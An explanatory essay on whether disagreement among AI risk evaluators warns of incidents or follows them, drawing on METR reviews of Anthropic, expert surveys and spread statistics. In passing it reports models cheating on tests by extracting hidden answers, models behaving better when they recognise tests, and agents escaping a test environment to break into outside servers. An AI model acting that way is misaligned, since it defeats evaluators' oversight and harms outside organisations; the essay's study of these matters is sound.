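# Disagreement among evaluators as a leading or lagging signal of AI risk

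## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Companies that build advanced AI models, and a few outside organisations, try to judge how dangerous each new model is, mostly before release and sometimes again afterwards. They publish test reports, risk reports and reviews. Researchers survey experts about the same dangers, and forecasters estimate their probabilities. These people often disagree. Economists and finance researchers have long studied whether disagreement among forecasters, which they call "dispersion", carries information about recessions or share prices. For AI, the question is whether wide disagreement about a model's danger signals later trouble or appears only after trouble has occurred.

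An *evaluator* is anyone who gives a recorded judgment of a model's danger. The *spread* is the distance between different evaluators' judgments on the same question.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model, which METR thought too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But it accepted the conclusion because of evidence gathered since the model's release, including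 its own tests.

The two bodies differed again over Anthropic's next report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public its research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while acknowledging in the private version of the report that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numbers hardly differed, and the dispute was over how to describe a figure almost at the threshold.

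An official who can delay a release, or a company deciding whether to adopt the model, now has two competent but conflicting opinions. Working out which is right takes expertise and access that few people have. If the disagreement is itself informative, using it would be much easier.

Disagreement between evaluators differs from individual uncertainty, which is how unsure one evaluator is, because evaluators can share a doubt without disagreeing. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly unsure how to read much of the evidence.

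### Who evaluates models, and what they produce

Company testers see the most of a model because they work with it during development. They usually produce a rating on the company's own scale and a decision about release. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the release of three models, OpenAI treated all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It placed none of them at High for self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to speed up AI research.

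Outside evaluators see what developers show them and what they can learn from publicly released models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists what the organisation produces: test reports on single models, reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and longer assessments that METR carries out itself. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does similar work. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also jointly found that a model called Kimi K3 is less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

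The terms of access affect what reaches the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Still, when a developer holds such a veto, published agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because readers cannot count the disagreements that were never published.

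Surveyed experts mostly judge AI in general and rarely a specific model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated the severity and likelihood of risks within their own expertise. All of them then picked the three areas, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%.

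Forecasters give a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Anyone can score that probability once the date has passed, which is rarely possible with a rating of "High". A *superforecaster* is someone with a measured record of very accurate forecasts on short-term questions. That record is weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that take decades to resolve, or on events that have never happened.

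### Abilities, likelihood of harm and safeguards

"How dangerous is this model?" covers at least three questions, and evaluators who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One kind of disagreement concerns what the model can do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three models, on software tasks to estimate the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if it excluded those attempts. METR made all three estimates from the same data and considered none of them robust.

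Evaluation results depend on the effort put into testing as well as on scoring. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Its best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Two teams could easily have reached opposite conclusions about that model while both reporting their results correctly.

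Safety standards define risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ability tests measure neither directly. Much depends on who uses the model and in what setting. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. The harms were most often associated with misuse and with failures of deployment and governance, and less often with defects in the model. An evaluator who looks only at the model can therefore assess it correctly and still miss harms that arise from how it is deployed, governed or used.

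Evaluators can also disagree about whether the safeguards suffice. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. It also reports that the institute found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Someone could cite these findings to support either optimism or pessimism. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these safeguards are too new to have a track record in use.

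Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the three questions separately. Its contents list includes one claim that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, another that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low, and a third that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. An outside reviewer can accept one claim and dispute another. In both of the METR reviews described above, the two bodies agreed that catastrophe was unlikely but disagreed about the quality of the evidence and the pace of progress.

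Sometimes there is no spread between evaluators to measure, because they answered different questions. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the company's High threshold for self-improvement. METR judged that the model fell short of Critical, a higher threshold on the same scale. These judgements are compatible. METR's reviews of Anthropic are easier to use, since some of them list the points in dispute. METR (2026), which reviews Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, has a heading for areas of disagreement. The main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, given that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

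### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. A committee of American economists dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy, and the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* sorts economic statistics by when they turn relative to those dates.

A *leading signal* changes before the event it is meant to indicate. For example, the length of the manufacturing working week is one of ten components of an index that turns about seven months before the economy does, according to its publisher, The Conference Board (2025). A *coincident signal* changes at the same time as the event. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) lists industrial production as one of four coincident components. A *lagging signal* changes only after the event. The unemployment rate, for example,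 typically keeps rising for two or three quarters after a recovery has begun (fe.training, *Leading, Lagging & Coincident Economic Indicators*).

These labels describe timing and nothing else. A leading signal can still be a poor one, if it often changes and no event follows.

For AI, the event is an *incident*, meaning a dated, recorded harm or serious misbehaviour by an AI system. One incident occurred during a routine test of hacking ability at UK AISI, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A worry about what a future model might do is not an incident, however many experts share it.

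No committee assigns dates to AI incidents, and the public databases differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes it, includes cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm, and keeps speculative harms in a separate category. The OECD's monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, according to the comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Which events count can change whether disagreement is a leading or lagging signal. If evaluators' judgments diverge in May, after a near miss in April and before people are harmed in June, their disagreement lags the near miss but leads the harm.

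Incidents are also hard to count. Many of the databases depend on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may capture the most publicized events rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Recorded incidents could rise after a public quarrel between evaluators simply because more journalists were looking.

A fourth possibility is that the spread carries no information about timing. It might widen because a new evaluator joined or someone reworded the question, or it might always be wide on certain subjects. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that expert raters of AI responses typically differed from one another by 0.598 points on the rating scale for responses about suicide and 0.461 points for those about attention deficit disorder, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The raters differed most where the stakes were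 highest, but a spread that is always wide on suicide doesn't indicate when something will go wrong.

### Harm, error and revision

Even if the spread in evaluators' estimates is a leading signal, it might precede several different things, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion. In a made-up example, five evaluators put the chance that a model causes a certain kind of incident within a year at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 42%. For another model, their estimates are 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16%. Both sets average 14%. What should anyone believe about the first model that they should not believe about the second?

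Most people who call disagreement a warning sign mean that *harm* is more likely when evaluators disagree. If they are right, models with a wide spread of forecasts should go on to have more incidents than models with the same average forecast but a narrower spread. The comparison has to hold the average fixed. Otherwise, the spread may seem to predict incidents only because it is correlated with the average.

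Or they might believe that the average forecast is more likely to be badly wrong, in either direction. Call this *error*. It does not imply more harm, because a wide spread could precede fewer incidents than expected as easily as more. Suppose that half of all models with a wide spread have a true 4% chance of an incident and the other half 24%. The average forecast of 14% is then wrong for every one of them, but their average incident rate is the same as for models on which every evaluator correctly forecast 14%.

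The remaining possibility is *revision*, in which the evaluators soon change their minds. An incident may cause this, but so will new test results or better access. Views on the pace of research at Anthropic, for example, changed quickly without an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before its investigation, but that most of the team afterwards put the pace at about double. Anthropic's own assessment also changed. In August it had put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but in early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Around that time, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research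 right now*.

Here *m* is the average forecast and *s* is the spread of the forecasts. The harm claim is that the probability of an incident rises with *s* when *m* stays the same. The error claim is that the distance between *m* and the truth rises with *s*. The revision claim is that the distance between *m* today and *m* some months later rises with *s*. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a study of forecasters in another field may provide evidence about error or revision but not about harm.

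### The rival answers and the state of the evidence

The spread in evaluators' judgments of a model is a leading signal if it widens before an incident, and a lagging signal if it widens only afterwards.

No published study seems to test either answer directly against AI incidents. The closest is probably *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026), which shows that developers can estimate how often a model will misbehave after release by simulating ordinary use beforehand. The estimates were informative and outperformed baselines drawn from deliberately difficult cases, but they are based on the model's behaviour and don't use evaluators' opinions.

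Safety researchers in aviation and cybersecurity use past incidents to predict future ones, but the review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Benchmark scores cannot fill this gap, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how models behave in the real world.

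Economists can compare the spread of forecasts with many past recessions, but nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI. The case for either answer therefore rests on evidence from other fields, chiefly economics and finance, some results about AI forecasts, and a small number of AI releases with both dated judgments and a dated incident. Any rule carried over from recessions or shares is, for now, a conjecture.

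## Choosing the evaluators and the question put to them

Testing whether the spread in evaluators' judgments warns of harm requires a spread worth measuring, which depends on who the evaluators are and exactly what they think they are being asked. No later calculation can repair mistakes made here, because no one can tell from the numbers alone whether the evaluators read the question in the same way.

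### Writing a question that can be settled

Suppose three evaluators rate the safety of a new model from 0 to 10 and give it 9, 5 and 2. The first works for the developer and is thinking of catastrophes, which they consider very unlikely. The second got past the model's safeguards in an afternoon and takes "safe" to mean "hard to misuse". The third works in child protection and distrusts the companies that will build products on the model. When asked how likely an agent running the model is to break into an outside organisation's computers within a year, each says about 10%. The seven-point gap came from their different interpretations of "safe", and a break-in would not show that any of them had been wrong.

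A usable question fixes the event, the threshold of harm, the date and the information each evaluator may see. For this model it might read:

> If the developer releases the model to the public by 31 January 2027, with the safeguards described in its system card, what is the probability that within twelve months of release an agent running the model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers and causes that organisation at least $100,000 in documented costs? The answer is "yes" if the AI Incident Database lists such a case by 30 April 2028. Evaluators may consult the system card and one agreed set of test results.

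The opening condition covers the possibility that the developer delays the release, and the last three months allow for late reports. Wording the question this precisely leaves out harm to children, so the third evaluator's main worry needs a separate question. A break-in that the victim keeps quiet also counts as a "no", so evaluators are partly forecasting what will become public.

The question should set the threshold for an event so that it happens with some models and not with others, because a warning rule can't be tested otherwise. If the threshold is a million deaths, most answers will be close to zero and there may never be an event to test them. If any unauthorised login counts, most answers will be close to 100%.

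MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study mentioned earlier, shows how precisely a real survey can define its question. The researchers gave examples of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They set 2030 as the end date and told the experts to assume "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks. Under those assumptions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. When the experts instead assumed that companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five kinds remained above 10%. If the survey hadn't specified which scenario to assume, some experts would probably have assumed the first and some the second, and the spread of their estimates would have partly reflected that difference.

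Even so, nobody will be able to score all of these forecasts. The definition of catastrophe also covered intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and two experts could disagree in 2030 about whether that had happened. If governments adopt new measures, nobody will be able to check the "business as usual" forecasts, which assume no such measures.

### The wording dispute in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

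Careful survey designers can still get a question wrong or misreport the answers. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The institute presented the average answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

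Critics pointed out that the question had not asked for a probability. It had asked for a share of votes, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose that an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36,

and since the institute scores these answers by squared error, 36% is her best answer. A colleague who also believes in a 23% chance, but trusts the panel never to be mistaken, should answer 23%. Their answers lie 13 points apart although they agree completely about AI.

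The critics had two further complaints. The institute's summary had left out the words "best matching", so a respondent who expected less progress than any scenario described would still have counted towards "slow". The slow scenario was also ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was far too advanced to be the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. So some of the disagreement on this question may have been about what AI could do in 2025.

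The institute chose the unusual format so that forecasters could be scored and would have an incentive to take care. In 2030 people may still argue about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it doesn't justify reading the answers as probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't tell us what respondents meant. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread the question, and others may have done the same. The critics proposed asking each expert separately for their own probability and for the expected vote. The damage was limited, since this was one of 18 questions and the institute said that its main findings did not depend on it.

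The answer format can matter even more than the question's wording. In a survey the institute published in 2023, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When respondents gave odds of "1 in X" and saw some rare events listed for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. This is an extreme case because people handle very small probabilities badly, but many questions about AI catastrophe involve probabilities in that range. A panel that mixed the two formats would show a huge spread that didn't reflect real disagreement.

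### Disagreement about standards and disagreement about facts

Evaluators who read a question the same way may still hold the model to different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four language models wrote the answers, and the raters did not know which model had written which. After training together on the scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and whether the answer made the chatbot's limits clear, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

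The raters agreed very little. The main statistic was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error. An ICC of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. With all ratings pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. An ICC also falls when the items being rated are similar, which may explain part of the result.

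The raters agreed least on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. On a second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, this factor scored −0.203, below the 0 expected from chance. By subject, the raters disagreed about as much over hallucinations as over suicide, and slightly less over self-harm and delusions.

The interviews explain the result on limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a high mark only if the chatbot stated outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 92% of all answers a 2. Rater A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not pretend to offer therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored as 4.

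Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment, so Jafari and colleagues reject averaging. In their view, a developer who trains or tests a model on such averages has adopted a standard that nobody chose or would defend. They also doubt that more discussion would help, because there is no independent right answer for the raters to discover, and long discussion may only produce conformity. A larger panel might not converge either. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness.

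The case against averaging is strong for the chatbot's limits but weaker for some other factors. For active listening, for example, the ICC rises from 0.295 for a single rater to 0.556 for the average of all three, so the average does carry information there. The study also had only three raters, and each rated each answer once, so we can't tell how consistent each rater was. The paper's description of its harm scales is also inconsistent. According to the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, higher harm scores mean more harm. Rater C gave the highest scores on those scales, so it is unclear whether C considered the answers more or less dangerous than the other raters did.

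Other studies suggest that the low agreement is not specific to these three people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated concerning behaviour by chatbots, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.31. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of ratings was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which made up 27.5% of 229 disagreements.

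Raters A and C disagreed about whether an answer should contain the words "I am an AI", though they could easily have agreed on whether it did. Nothing that later happened to a user would settle that disagreement. By contrast, whether people who receive such an answer go on to seek help is a question of fact, which researchers could answer by following them up. To tell disagreements about standards from disagreements about facts, researchers can ask each evaluator what observation would change their rating. If there is none, the disagreement is about standards.

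In practice, evaluators often mix the severity of harm with its likelihood. The psychiatrists' scores for the two had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that they gave one overall impression of risk twice. They also had to guess at missing facts. One pointed out that raters must imagine the person receiving the answer and may imagine different people.

This difference matters for a warning signal because people's standards probably change slowly, so the disagreement they cause carries little information about timing. Nor can that disagreement indicate error, because there is no true value to compare the average with. Disagreement about facts could at least change when trouble is near. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating wide disagreement as a reason for more cautious chatbot behaviour or human review. That may be sensible, but they did not test whether the answers that divided the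 raters later caused more harm.

### Who is on the panel, and what they can see

The people who choose a panel partly determine how much its members will disagree. Jafari and colleagues deliberately picked three psychiatrists with different specialisms, theoretical approaches and patients. This is a good way to find the range of professional opinion, but the resulting disagreement is not comparable with that among three colleagues in the same clinic. The psychiatrists had all trained in the United States, so a more international panel might have disagreed in other ways.

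The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a panel recruits several known sceptics between one model's release and the next, its spread will probably widen even if the second model is no more dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys and notes that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Recruiting from different professions does not guarantee variety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, although individuals differed widely.

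Shared training and sources narrow the spread of evaluators' estimates without making them more accurate. If five evaluators all rely on one developer's test report, and the report missed an important ability, they might put the chance of an incident at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5% when it is really 20%. They agree closely because they all inherited the same mistake. It therefore helps to count the separate bodies of evidence behind a set of judgments as well as the number of evaluators. For instance, when METR reviews a claim using only Anthropic's own report, agreement between the two counts for less than two independent findings would.

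Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to the model, and that access changes over time. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine its internal records of the attack. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators wider access in general.

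Changes in what evaluators have seen can move the spread of their judgments in either direction. Outsiders who have seen only the published figures may agree simply because they have the same information. If two of them then see internal records, their judgments may diverge from the others', widening the spread even though the model has not changed. If everyone sees the records, the spread may narrow again. To interpret a change in the spread, a reader needs to know what each evaluator had seen at the time of the judgment. Having everyone judge from the same file removes this problem but excludes what the best-informed evaluators know. Where possible, it seems better to collect two judgments from each evaluator, one based on the common file and one based on everything they know.

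### How silence narrows the spread

A recorded spread of estimates includes only the evaluators who gave one. Suppose ten testers privately put the chance of an incident at 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 20, 30 and 40%. Their average is 11.8%. If the three most worried say nothing, the remaining answers run from 2 to 6% and average 4%, and a reader would see a consensus that the risk is low. The same can happen with stock analysts when pessimists stop publishing instead of recommending a sale.

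Evaluators inside AI companies may have strong reasons to stay quiet. This became an open dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the news came out on 1 October, and that OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

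Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that the rules for the investigation were still being worked out while it went on. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason given to her was access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

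OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

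The effect on the spread does not depend on which account is right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and that people cannot tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier can get them fired. If employees believe this, some will keep their doubts to themselves even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. But the three are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a measurement of how freely OpenAI's staff spoke before and after the dismissals. Open dissent was not rare beforehand. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for slower AI development.

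The timing of the dismissals could also mislead a study of incidents. They came about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when one might expect judgments of the company's models to diverge. If staff became more guarded in those weeks, the recorded spread could have stayed flat or narrowed while private disagreement grew, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that disagreement had not grown. Anonymous answers would reduce the problem, as would publishing how many invited people declined to answer.

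### Checking a claim that experts disagree

A reader who comes across such a claim can ask:

- What was the exact question, and does the summary report the same thing?
- Could an observation by a stated date settle it? If not, the dispute is probably about standards.
- Did all the experts judge the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and the same information?
- How did the organisers choose the panel, and has its membership changed since the last round?
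- How many separate bodies of evidence do the judgments rest on?
- When did each expert answer, and had they already seen the others' answers or heard of an incident?
- Who declined to answer, and who could have blocked publication or penalised an unwelcome opinion?

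## Measuring the spread and separating it from uncertainty

A panel of evaluators can look united or divided depending on how an analyst measures the spread of their answers to the same question. The spread does not show how uncertain each evaluator is, so that must be measured separately.

### Three measures and when they mislead

The *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance between an answer and the average. To calculate it, the analyst squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root. The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. When the answers are probabilities, both measures are usually in percentage points.

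Suppose one pair of evaluators puts the chance of an incident at 0.12% and 20%, and another pair at 40% and 60%. Both gaps are about 20 percentage points. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% means odds of 0.25 and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The first pair's odds differ by a factor of about 208, and the second pair's by a factor of 2.25. The *distance in log-odds* is the natural logarithm of that factor, which is about 5.3 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second.

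Percentage points are the better measure for weighing expected costs. If an incident would cost $1 billion, forecasts of 0.12% and 20% imply expected losses of $1.2 million and $200 million, while forecasts of 40% and 60% imply $400 million and $600 million. The gap is about $200 million in both cases. Log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to close a disagreement. To move from 0.12% to 20%, an evaluator would need evidence that is 208 times as likely to appear if an incident is coming as if it is not. Moving from 40% to 60% takes evidence only 2.25 times as likely.

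Four made-up panels show how far the measures can diverge:

| Five evaluators' estimates (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) | Standard deviation of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 64 | 22.9 | 15 | 1.71 |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 24 | 8.7 | 15 | 1.24 |
| 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 20.0 | 20 | 0.91 |
| 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.90 |

The standard deviation is sensitive to outliers because it squares distances. In the first panel, the evaluator at 64% accounts for about three quarters of the total squared distance. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) therefore uses plain distances, and calculates each forecaster's average distance from all the others. Here, the evaluator at 64% is on average 55 points from the rest of the panel, while each of the others averages between 19 and 24 points. This shows whom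 to question first.

The interquartile range has the opposite weakness, because it ignores extreme answers. It is the same for the first two panels, although the highest estimate is 64% in the first and 24% in the second. Ignoring an extreme answer is sensible if it may be a typing error, but with dangerous models the outlier may be the only evaluator who has found the flaw.

Spread measured in percentage points also depends on the average estimate. If the average is 1%, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 10 points, but at an average of 50% it can reach 50. A researcher who compares models by their spread in points will therefore tend to pick out those with higher average estimates. Log-odds have no such ceiling, but they can magnify differences that nobody would act on. For example, one in a million and one in ten thousand are further apart in log-odds than 10% and 90%. An estimate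 of zero has no log-odds, so the analyst must replace it with some small number, and the result may depend heavily on the number chosen.

None of these measures distinguishes a panel with two camps from one with evenly scattered opinions. If half the evaluators say 10% and half say 50%, the standard deviation is 20 points, as in the third panel above. It seems best to publish the individual answers and give the spread in both points and log-odds.

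### Splitting the variance of a yes-or-no event

For a yes-or-no event, an evaluator's probability gives a measure of their uncertainty. If the outcome is counted as 1 when the incident happens and 0 when it does not, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) for an evaluator who gives the incident a probability *p*. The variance is zero when the evaluator is certain either way and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at 50%.

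Now suppose that an official has no reason to trust one evaluator more than another and adopts the opinion of one chosen at random. The official's overall probability is then the average of the evaluators' probabilities, *m*, and the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Part of that total comes from the evaluators' own doubts and part from the differences between them:

- average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *m* − average of *p*²
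- variance of *p* = average of *p*² − *m*²

When the two lines are added, the average of *p*² cancels, which leaves *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). So

***m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.**

The first term on the right is individual uncertainty and the second is the spread.

For the panel at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 64%, the average is 20% and the total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160. The individual terms are 0.0099, 0.0475, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.2304, which average 0.108. The variance of the five probabilities is 0.052, so the spread accounts for about a third of the total. (The sum works only if the analyst divides by five when calculating that variance. Many programs divide by four, which gives 0.066.)

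If all five evaluators said 20%, the average would still be 20% and the total still 0.160, but all of that total would be individual uncertainty and none of it spread. If four were certain the event would not happen and the fifth was certain it would, the average and total would again be unchanged, but the total would be entirely spread.

For a single yes-or-no event, the average probability already determines how unsure to be. Disagreement around that average therefore adds no uncertainty, although people often argue that it does. The spread affects how much there may be to learn. If the official discovered which member of the first panel was right, the probability could move from 20% to anything between 1% and 64%. In the panel where everyone says 20%, the same discovery would change nothing. A wide spread gives some reason to expect larger revisions, but it does not follow from the arithmetic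 that an incident is more likely.

One weakness of the split is that a probability alone doesn't show how firmly the evaluator holds it. One evaluator may say 20% after studying a thousand test runs, and another may say 20% because it seems a reasonable guess, but *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.160 for both. New evidence would probably change the second evaluator's estimate much more, so it helps to ask each of them how much their estimate might change after another month of testing.

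The other weakness is more serious for catastrophic risks. When probabilities are low, the spread accounts for a small share of the variance even if the evaluators' estimates differ by a large factor. For the pair at 0.12% and 20%, the share is 11%. For the panel that runs from 0.01% to 2%, it is less than 1%, although the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. A finding that disagreement explains 1% of the variance could therefore describe experts who nearly agree or experts who disagree about whether a danger deserves any attention.

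### Agreement is not confidence

Evaluators also forecast quantities, such as how many incidents will occur in a year. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, so the forecaster has to give a range or a full set of probabilities. *Term Structure of Uncertainty* (Binder, McElroy and Sheng) defines individual uncertainty as the variance of one forecaster's probability distribution, and measures disagreement between forecasters separately. Most surveys ask only for a single number, so economists have often used the spread of forecasts as a substitute for uncertainty.

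In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1992, first published in 1987), Zarnowitz and Lambros warned against assuming that the spread of forecasts tracks uncertainty. Forecasts can be close together or far apart whether the forecasters are confident or very unsure, so the relationship has to be tested with data.

Zarnowitz and Lambros used a quarterly survey that had asked American business economists since 1968 for both a single forecast and a set of probabilities. They compared the two for 80 regular participants. For growth in national output, measured in current dollars, the standard deviation between forecasters was 0.39 points when the target year had about a quarter and a half left to run, while the forecasters' own distributions had an average standard deviation of 0.81 points. With four and a half quarters left, the standard deviation between forecasters was the larger,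 at 1.14 points compared with 0.98. For inflation, the spread between forecasters was smaller than the average spread of their own distributions at every horizon.

So the spread mostly understated uncertainty, especially when the outcome was near. The method may have exaggerated the gap between the two, because forecasters divided their probability among bands one percentage point wide, and Zarnowitz and Lambros discarded the most confident answers, which put all the probability in one band.

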